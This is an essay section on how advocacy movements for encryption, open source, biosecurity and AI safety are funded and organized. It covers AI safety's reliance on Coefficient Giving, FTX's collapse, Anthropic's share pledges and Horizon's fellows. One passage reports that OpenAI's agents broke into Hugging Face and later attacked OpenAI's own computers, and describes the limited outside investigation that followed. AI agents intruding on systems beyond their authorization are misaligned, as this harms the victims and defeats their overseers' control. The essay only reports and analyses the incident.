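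The evidence that voters support regulating AI companies is better. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that midterm voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by double digits. Buchanan's respondents listed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI. Legislators can therefore support strict rules without much risk of losing votes. But so few voters rank AI as their top issue that legislators probably won't lose many votes by passing a weak law either.

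### What each side plans for 2028

The Future of Life Institute quickly claimed success. Its official statement, *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026), said that Americans in both "ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who wanted to regulate AI. This claim is hard to reconcile with the defeat of most of the Republicans whom Public First backed. Carson said his network "showed our might" and described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

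Guardrails Alliance had set itself a stricter test in October. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that the question was whether candidates who took AI money and opposed real regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly understand the money as a central reason. Several such candidates did lose, but there is little evidence that people saw the money as a central reason. The group says it will keep trying to make AI money "politically toxic". Some Democrats object that its attacks on members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

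Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says "2028 will show who actually cares." Hashim and Irwin expect its next campaign to be much more partisan. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect voters in 2028 to judge the Democrats on what they did with their majority, and doubt that such a varied group of winners will agree on what to do.

Leading the Future also pointed out before the election that an AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. Even with 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes. Public First had tried to build support among Republicans, but Ricketts was its only success among the five Gage lists.

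## Who pays for these movements and what dependence does to them

These movements spend most of their money on programmers, researchers, lawyers and policy staff between elections, and only a small part on campaigns. Each movement has raised its money from different sources.

### Fortunes, members, dues and grants

A few wealthy people in the computer industry funded the first encryption groups. Mitch Kapor paid for much of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's early work with money from his software company, Lotus, and John Gilmore and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also contributed. Telephone and computer companies soon donated too. In 1994 the foundation's Washington staff helped negotiate the telephone wiretapping law and its exemption for encryption, but many supporters thought a civil liberties group should not have helped write such a law. Jerry Berman, who had led the negotiations,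 left to found the Center for Democracy and Technology with company backing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation moved to San Francisco and came to rely more on individuals. It now has more than 30,000 members, so losing any one of them would not force it to close.

Signal's developers received nearly $3 million between 2013 and 2016 from the Open Technology Fund, which the American government finances to help people get around censorship. In 2018 Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, provided $50 million to start the Signal Foundation, and by the end of that year he had lent it about $105 million without interest. Signal expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025, so the loan would cover about two years at that rate. It now asks its users for donations.

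Open-source foundations get most of their money from companies. The Linux Foundation's largest members each pay $500,000 a year and get a seat on its board. In January 2016 the foundation stopped letting individual supporters elect directors. Karen Sandler, who had planned to stand, ran a charity that was funding a lawsuit to enforce copyleft against VMware, a corporate member. The foundation gave other reasons for the change, and nobody has shown that VMware asked for it, but programmers who cared about copyleft lost their vote in the richest organization behind Linux.

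In biology, public grants pay for the research and private donors pay for much of the advocacy, partly because scientists are not allowed to use federal grants for lobbying. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent more than $40 million on biosecurity in the decade after 2000 and then moved on to other subjects. Open Philanthropy became the main replacement, starting with a $16 million grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2017. AI safety has had no equivalent of the NIH and few paying members, so it has depended on private donors like these for nearly all its funding.

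### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Companies pay for the open-source projects they notice, and for years they overlooked OpenSSL, a free program that websites, phones and office equipment use to set up encrypted connections. In early 2014 about two-thirds of websites ran on server software that usually relied on it. Yet the foundation that handled the project's money received only about $2,000 a year in donations. The rest of its income came from consulting, which never brought in as much as $1 million in a year. Only one programmer worked on the code full time.

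On New Year's Eve 2011, the project had accepted a small feature called "heartbeat", which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent a four-letter word and claimed it was 64,000 letters long, the server returned the word followed by almost 64,000 characters of whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords or the private key that protected the whole site. The attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked and would leave almost no trace.

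An engineer at Google and a Finnish security company independently found the flaw, known as Heartbleed, and the project announced it on April 7, 2014. By one estimate it affected 17 per cent of secure web servers, about half a million. People who read the news sent OpenSSL about $9,000 in the following days. Later that month, companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund at the Linux Foundation. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit.

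More money might have prevented Heartbleed, since the one person who reviewed the new feature missed a mistake that a second reviewer could have caught. But even Apple, which had plenty of money, had disclosed a comparable mistake in its own encryption code two months earlier.

The companies rescued the project that had embarrassed them, but other projects remained underfunded. Volunteers were still maintaining Log4j when attackers exploited it in 2021. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using a false name had spent more than two years winning the trust of its one overworked maintainer. The cypherpunks had won the right to publish encryption code, but winning it did not provide anyone to maintain the code.

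### The collapse of FTX

For a few months in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried seemed likely to end AI safety's reliance on Open Philanthropy. In February his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, biosecurity and other causes. The *New York Times* reported that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had directed more than $530 million to over 70 AI companies, laboratories and researchers, though $500 million of that was FTX's investment in Anthropic.

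Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe also spent at least $70 million on pandemic prevention in little more than a year, according to the *Washington Post*. Some of it went to Guarding Against Pandemics, a group Gabe ran that lobbied Congress to spend $30 billion on preparing for the next outbreak. A super PAC that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million on a single House primary in Oregon. Its candidate, Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and campaigned on preventing pandemics, lost badly.

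FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, after using billions of dollars of its customers' money. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. It remains unclear how much of the $160 million had reached grantees.

Groups that FTX had already paid risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law can let a failed company's lawyers recover gifts it made while insolvent, so grantees had to decide whether to spend what they had received. Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities that housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, later repaid all of the $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million, on the grounds that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers. FTX's lawyers went to court to get records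 of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. The news organization ProPublica had been promised $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity, and it returned the third it had received.

The Future Fund closed at once. Guarding Against Pandemics lost its leader and its main donor within days and never recovered, although its $30 billion plan had already stalled in Congress. Effective Ventures began to break up into separate organizations the next year. Most established AI safety groups survived, largely because Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply for help. But it also paused most new commitments on AI and pandemics while it worked out what it could afford. Its founders' fortune came mainly from shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, and those shares fell by almost two-thirds during 2022. The movement's two largest funders ran into financial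 trouble in the same year partly because rising interest rates had hurt both technology shares and cryptocurrencies.

The head of an animal welfare group says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). AI safety funding, however, barely became less concentrated in the three years after FTX failed.

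### How concentrated the money is

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its largest source of money is still Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by a smaller grantmaker and last updated on November 1, lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

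| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1,000 million | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | $100 million | 5% |
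| Seven others | $32 million | 6% | $138 million | 7% |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | | **$1,852 million** | |

A count of 13 funders overstates how many choices an applicant has. Economists who study monopolies use a better measure, which divides 1 by the sum of the squared funding shares. Four funders who each give a quarter of the money count as four. If one of them gives 97 per cent and the others give 1 per cent each, they count as only 1.06. By this measure, AI safety had about 1.8 effective funders in 2025 and has about 3.0 in 2026.

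These numbers are less precise than they look. Manifund says its figures are often best guesses, and the $1 billion for 2026 is Coefficient's allocation for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If a quarter of it went to risks other than AI, Coefficient's share would be 47 per cent. The 2025 figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Excluding that money, Coefficient's AI fund made up about 67 per cent of the total.

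The table also counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which has its own row because it makes grants to people entering the field. The table leaves out other money, including Astralis's 2025 grants, the Future of Life Institute's $7 million, and everything governments and AI companies spend on their own safety research. An organization that can get a government contract, or whose staff can get jobs at Anthropic, is less dependent on Coefficient than these shares suggest.

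Counting by donor instead of by grantmaker pushes the estimate the other way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute only money from Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. He was also due to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund run by the people behind LessWrong. Some applicants who think they are approaching a second or third funder are therefore asking for Moskovitz's money again.

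The fall in Coefficient's share from 72 to 54 per cent is real progress, but nearly half of it comes from one new funder, the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, Coefficient would still have 62 per cent in 2026. The foundation's wealth consists of a large stake in OpenAI, and by November it had not published a list of its AI grants.

### What a dominant funder chooses

A funder that provides more than half the money influences which organizations exist. Coefficient's CEO, Alexander Berger, said in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that safety groups such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it, and no company had an obvious reason to pay for that when Redwood started. The British government's AI Security Institute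 now does similar work, so in this case a donor's unusual choice seems to have benefited everyone.

However, Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, and groups outside its plans have trouble getting in. It acknowledges the results in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It admits that it was slow to recognize that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was "playing catch-up". It also says that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". That was a serious gap by 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress and the movement had few friends among them.

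Coefficient has since become more active in designing the field. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, through which it asks founders to start new AI safety organizations and offers a list of initiatives it wants someone to take on. According to Manifund, funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million. This is a quick way to fill known gaps, but the resulting organizations will share their funder's view of where the gaps are.

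Tallinn has different priorities, including speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which would make AI companies' work much harder. Even one other large donor therefore broadens what the movement can ask for. But his fund also has limits. On October 3, 2026, it withdrew a grant recommendation it had announced three days earlier, citing public statements by the recipient that it found objectionable. The organization that runs the fund's grant rounds also says it does not want to support work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". It also mentions advocacy of violence, which most donors would refuse to back, but "inflame" is a much vaguer standard. A group planning a loud but peaceful protest would have to guess whether the fund would object, and could most easily avoid the risk by planning a quieter one.

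### Using the donors against the movement

Opponents can also attack a movement's funders instead of its arguments. In 2025 OpenAI, which was in a legal fight with Elon Musk, subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticized it, including the Midas Project and Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53. OpenAI asked for documents about their funding to find out whether Musk was behind them. Encode and the Midas Project both said he was not. Encode received its subpoena while the legislature was considering SB 53 and had to make time for lawyers, but Newsom signed the bill about six weeks later. *Politico* had raised similar suspicions in 2023 about Open Philanthropy's money and the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in government offices.

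Smith notes that Coefficient's early ties to effective altruism have made it a target for people in the industry who think fears about AI are overblown. Bankman-Fried's 25-year sentence for fraud made such attacks easier. Berger said that the movement's name "has a lot of baggage".

Some of the criticism is about accountability rather than guilt by association. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that governments must justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropists face fewer such constraints. She considers this an advantage because it lets them take risks. Berger thinks philanthropy is well suited to causes that would never win majority support. Both arguments are persuasive for malaria research or shrimp welfare. They are weaker for AI policy, where donors often want a law that will bind everyone, including the majority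 who were not consulted.

Several of Coefficient's grantees have tried to protect themselves by keeping its share of their income below half. If a group will take no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures. Coefficient calls this an implicit match, and argues that groups also need donors who fit their politics or region, since a European policy group, for example, is more credible with European money.

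### Money from AI company shares

The largest new source of money is the AI industry. Anthropic went public on November 18, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The FTX estate had sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion in 2024, when the company was worth less than $20 billion.

The possible donations are on a scale that AI safety has never seen. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources:

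- **The company.** Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. It has not said when the fund will start giving.
- **The staff.** Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give. Most of them cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.
- **The founders.** The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the $83 offer price. Anthropic's own filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

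*TechCrunch* valued the first two sources at $156 billion the day after the sale, when the shares traded at about $95. Four days later the shares closed at $87.64, and the same calculation gave $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the Public Benefit Fund by about $847 million, a little less than Coefficient is allocating to all catastrophic risks this year. On November 20, the second day of trading, the shares fell by $8.26, which reduced the fund's value by $7 billion, nearly four times the total Manifund lists for all AI safety in 2026. The founders' pledge had risen in value by more than $30 billion in the month before the sale. In late October, Sataua (2026) valued it at nearly $80 billion, based on the last private price, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

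Much of this money will go to other causes. Donors have mentioned global health, animal welfare and Bay Area charities, and the founders have not decided who will receive theirs. But if 1 per cent of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would exceed Coefficient's allocation for this year. Some funders are already acting in expectation of more money. On November 30 Coefficient committed another $3.5 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, most of them in global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that Coefficient is spending faster partly because it expects other donors to bring much more money in the next few years.

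FTX's grantees also made plans around wealth that existed mainly as a market price. Anthropic is a real business with enormous revenue, so a repeat of the fraud is unlikely, but its shares could still lose most of their value. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), by the founder of Manifund, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted put the chance above 10 per cent. Chen also suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI, in which case a crash would reduce the older donors' wealth at the same time as the new donors'.

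Another of Chen's commenters replied that this might not matter, because funding would be worth much less in such a world. That depends on the cause of the crash. If investors lose faith because the models have stopped improving, the danger recedes too. If the shares fall because a model did something terrible, or because a government shut a company down, the movement would have to respond to its biggest emergency with a fraction of its budget.

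### Who paid for the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited in three outside researchers. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and the third was Redwood's chief scientist. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* noted that Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million the previous November. It concluded that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so the budget for examining AI would shrink just as the case for examining it grew stronger.

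The claim is wrong about this investigation. Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from Facebook shares, and the grant to Redwood predates Anthropic's sale of shares by a year. METR accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free computing on its models but did not pay for the work. A fall in OpenAI's value in July would not have stopped anyone from investigating.

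The connection is closer if one counts indirect funding, because METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, were both early investors in Anthropic. METR's policy also seems to have changed. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half its funding. The stricter rule costs METR more as those employees get richer. TNW is therefore more convincing about the future, when groups that want to grow will find most of the new money in AI shares.

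In July the investigators depended much more on OpenAI's permission than on anybody's share price. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own computers, and how well OpenAI had handled the whole affair. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it let them directly quote at most thirty passages of the agents' reasoning.

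OpenAI was also generous in some ways. The researchers had planned a two-day visit, and OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they complained about gaps. They could state that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Their fifth footnote contains the best evidence of self-censorship in any of these movements. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the three researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating what to remove. They stand by their conclusions, and an organization that wanted to hide the problem would be unlikely to publish the footnote. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been different.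 A larger or more varied group of donors would not have helped, because METR feared losing access to the companies.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for the sort of access the National Transportation Safety Board has. By statute, the board investigates every civil plane crash in the United States, and an airline cannot choose the dates or edit the report. Investigators with that power would depend less on the companies' goodwill. Congress would have to fund them, though, and a president can weaken a body that depends on the government, as happened to the American office for testing AI models.

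### Giving shares away and turning money down

Coefficient has tried to remove its financial interest in AI companies. It sometimes invests in businesses that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and in October 2026 it announced that it would donate any shares it received to a charity that buys mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that this is meant to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy "credibly independent". Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will profit if research that Coefficient funds leads to a new rule that makes one of those businesses more valuable. Manifund reports that these investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

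The arrangement applies by default, so Coefficient can make exceptions, and it covers only future investments. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their existing Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not gain personally. According to Pollard, they have not named the non-profit, so outsiders cannot check what it does with the money. Giving away shares also does not reduce Coefficient's dominance. A grantee that fears losing Coefficient's support has the same reason to be careful whether or not Coefficient owns part of an AI company.

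Astralis, a European foundation, addresses both problems. It pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, governments and political parties active in AI policy. It still expects to move about $100 million in 2026, after raising a little over $30 million in its first 18 months. But that is only about 5 per cent of Manifund's total, and its donors, like most rich people, may own technology shares. Its rule also excludes the fastest-growing source of money in the field. If Anthropic's staff give as much as they have pledged, funders that follow Astralis's example will probably provide a smaller share of AI safety funding even as their budgets grow.

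## From volunteers to professional staff

Donors to these movements mostly pay for staff because they assume that an organized movement achieves more than a disorganized one. The best-known test of that assumption is *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by the sociologist William Gamson. He took a random sample of 53 American groups, many of them trade unions, that had challenged some authority between 1800 and 1945, and recorded how they were organized, what they did and what they won.

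*The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a university textbook chapter, sets out his definitions. A group was centralized if one dominant leader or a central committee ran it. It was bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, a list of formal members and at least three levels of internal division. Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as the legitimate representative of some interest, and it won new advantages if its supporters got benefits that it had sought. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, lists the four outcomes that result:

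| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted by opponents** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption (not the legal kind) | Collapse |

The cypherpunks came closest to preemption in this sense. The government relaxed export controls on published encryption source code in 2000 without ever treating their mailing list as a party to negotiations. AI safety advocates have sometimes come closer to co-optation, as when governments invited them to summits and then signed nonbinding declarations.

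In Gamson's sample, 58 per cent of the groups won acceptance, new advantages or both. Among groups that were both centralized and bureaucratic, 75 per cent won new advantages, compared with 15 per cent of those that were neither, according to *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* (Selvaradov, 2024), a student essay that cites Gamson's book. Formal splits, which 43 per cent of the groups suffered, were also associated with failure, and Kretschmer notes that decentralized groups were far more likely to split.

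Gamson was comparing organizations, so these numbers are weaker evidence against diffuse movements than they seem. A movement with no overall leader can contain several centralized, bureaucratic groups. His results are better evidence that the Electronic Frontier Foundation needs a board than that programmers as a whole need a single leader.

Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and concluded that organization and tactics had no effect. He found that a simple model, in which every group had the same chance of success each year, fitted the record better. Successes clustered in national crises, and a group's yearly chance of success was about the same as the yearly chance of a crisis. If that chance is 5 per cent, a group that lasts five years has a 23 per cent chance of being active during a crisis, and a group that lasts twenty years has a 64 per cent chance. Organization could therefore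 still help by keeping a group going until a crisis comes, even if it makes no difference after that.

*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reports that other researchers mostly sided with Gamson. One team analyzed Gamson's original data, a version with Goldstone's corrections and a version with its own, and concluded that groups without factions did better. Another reanalysis, described in the textbook chapter, found that centralized and bureaucratic groups were more likely to win acceptance but no more likely to win new advantages. The chapter suggests that officials find it easier to deal with a group that has an identifiable leader. The sample of 53 groups is too small, and includes too many unions, to settle the argument.

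### What paid staff change

In a 1988 study of 13 groups in the American abortion rights movement, Suzanne Staggenborg found that groups with paid staff and formal procedures lasted longer and raised more money from foundations. They also worked better in coalitions, because their staff had time to attend meetings, and they preferred lobbying and lawsuits to direct action. Volunteers had mostly started the movement and invented its tactics, and professionals kept it going when public interest fell.

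Paid staff can also drive volunteers away. Kleidman (1994) lists this as one of three patterns in earlier research. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward went further in *Poor People's Movements*, arguing that poor people win concessions through disruption and that building an organization distracts them from it. The textbook chapter gives the example of a peace group its author belonged to, whose one employee spent most of his time raising money that mostly paid his salary.

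Doing without formal structure does not get rid of leaders, however. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, described women's liberation groups that rejected formal structure on principle. Power went to circles of friends who talked to each other between meetings. They weren't conspiring, but the group couldn't take away power it had never given them. Women with full-time jobs were at a disadvantage because they lacked the time to form the right friendships. Freeman thought that such groups could get things done only if they were small, had similar members, kept to one narrow task, talked constantly and could do each other's jobs. A few programmers writing an email tool might meet those conditions, but a campaign to change the law in several countries would not.

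Much of AI safety research still relies on friendships. Transformer reports that most researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners elsewhere in the field, including at the AI companies. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. But entry to the field is becoming more formal. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

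### The split over the wiretap law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation moved its headquarters from Massachusetts to Washington in 1993. Jerry Berman, who ran it, had previously lobbied for the American Civil Liberties Union. The next year the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, pressed Congress for the telephone wiretapping law. Berman's staff expected a bill of this kind to pass and worked with its sponsors to narrow it. The final text exempted encryption and online services, and it set a stricter legal test for obtaining records of whom people emailed.

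The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had wanted to stop the bill altogether. They now had to explain to Congress why they opposed a bill that the best-known digital rights group had helped write. The bill passed in October 1994 without a recorded vote. Berman left that December, and several of the policy staff joined him at the new Center for Democracy and Technology.

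Only part of what Berman won has lasted. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the wiretap law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Both halves of the old organization sued, and in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled against them two to one. The encryption exemption is still in the statute.

The split seems to have done the encryption movement little harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Bernstein's lawsuit and built the machine that broke DES, while the Center for Democracy and Technology brought together the cryptographers who wrote the 1997 paper on key recovery. A single organization would have found it awkward to sue the government while its Washington staff bargained with officials. Gamson's finding about splits doesn't contradict this, because he counted what each group won for itself. The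 textbook chapter argues that a movement gains from having several kinds of organization. In the civil rights movement, for example, one group won cases in court while another organized sit-ins.

Still, nobody outside the foundation had authorized Berman to make a deal. The cypherpunks could denounce his compromise but could not vote on it.

### Debian's constitution

Volunteers have put together Debian, a version of Linux, since 1993. Its founder, Ian Murdock, led the project first, followed by Bruce Perens, whom he chose as his successor. This arrangement stopped working well as the project grew to hundreds of people, most of whom had never met. In December 1998 the developers adopted a constitution, and they can vote on project decisions.

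Debian's developers elect a project leader every year. They rank the candidates, and the winner is normally the one who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. The leader can appoint people to jobs and speak for the project, but cannot make anyone work. Developers can overrule the leader by a general vote. To join, an applicant has to prove who they are and show technical skill and an understanding of the project's principles, so Debian knows exactly who its members are.

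In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community*, Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro (2007) followed an open source project from 1993 to 2006. They found that members gave their leaders formal authority but limited it with democratic checks, which let members experiment with how much leadership they wanted. Over time, members accepted a broader role for leaders than their first rules had described and came to value organizing work as well as programming skill.

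Money was harder to agree on. In 2006 the leader, Anthony Towns, and several colleagues raised funds outside the project to pay two volunteers to work full time on the next release, due in December. Some developers thought this insulted everyone who worked for nothing, and a few did less work in protest. The developers voted down a motion to remove Towns, and the release came out the following April, four months late. It might have been even later without the payments, but the quarrel fits the pattern in Kleidman's list.

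Debian's rules also determine who may speak for it. In 2021 thousands of programmers signed rival open letters about whether Richard Stallman should return to the board of the Free Software Foundation. Debian's developers voted on several options and chose to make no statement. In December 2023 they approved a statement criticizing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but European negotiators had reached a deal on the Act a few weeks earlier. The paid staff of the open-source foundations had been working on the text for months. Debian's statement had clearer authority behind it, but the foundations had more influence because they acted before the deal was reached.

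### The Horizon fellows

The AI safety movement placed some of its professionals directly in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to work temporarily in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such fellows' salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022.

*Politico* brought the programme to wide attention in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article counted more than a dozen AI fellows. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments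 of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and wanted particular policies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as bias, and that licensing would protect the biggest companies from competitors.

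Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, test applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy spokesman said that strict rules would cost the largest companies most, since smaller ones were not building dangerous systems. Both pointed out that other non-profits also pay for fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot said he hoped government would one day employ enough experts to make such programmes unnecessary.

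The denial about beliefs was incomplete. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. *Politico* showed that the fellows had access, but not that they had changed a bill, and Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law. Senators' offices said that the senators and their own staff made the decisions, and one committee's fellow had worked mainly on a law about computer chips.

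The programme survived the criticism and the change of president. By late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others at the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times its starting grant. Horizon said that its fellows and donors spanned the political spectrum and that host offices decided what fellows worked on. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of limits on chip exports.

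Those limits were the newspaper's main example of possible influence. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced AI chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill. The Senate added the proposal to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

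Horizon's more lasting effect may be on who works in government, because many fellows get permanent jobs there. Haas thought specialists' influence could outlast a crisis in this way. A staff member who owes her career to a fellowship may have no further contact with its donors, and may never have agreed with them. That makes the influence harder to trace, which worries the critics.

### Whether AI safety needs a mass movement

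By 2025 many advocates thought that expert advice had stopped working and that they needed public support. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that building a mass movement would be a mistake because their demands are technical. Such a movement needs a goal that stays the same for years. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union had one, and it united people with very different reasons for wanting to leave. But AI safety advocates have to change their demands as the technology changes. If a movement had formed to stop AI development at GPT-4's abilities, its demand would now be unworkable, and members might treat any new one as a betrayal.

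Success would also be hard to see. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could check whether deaths were falling, but no public statistic shows whether the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen. Leicht expects people who join because of jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies to take over the movement, since their complaints are easier to understand and act on.

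He also thinks organizing the public could spoil existing support. In his view, senators voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws partly because public opposition looked genuine. If safety donors had paid to organize it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as a fake grassroots campaign. He would prefer several narrow groups that each speak for real people with a particular concern, and considers Encode, whose members are young, a good example.

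Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues for a broader base. *Transformer* gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes partly from within the movement. The article says that advocates deliberately kept the public out, and that industry lobbyists and populists filled the gap. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke about computer hardware that few passers-by would have understood.

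Alex McCoy of Humans First, a campaign group, told *Transformer* that Congress will pass laws on AI one way or another, and that organized groups of voters will shape them. He would build a movement around jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. John Sherman, who runs another campaign group, calls these issues "side roads" compared with extinction, the danger that worries him most.

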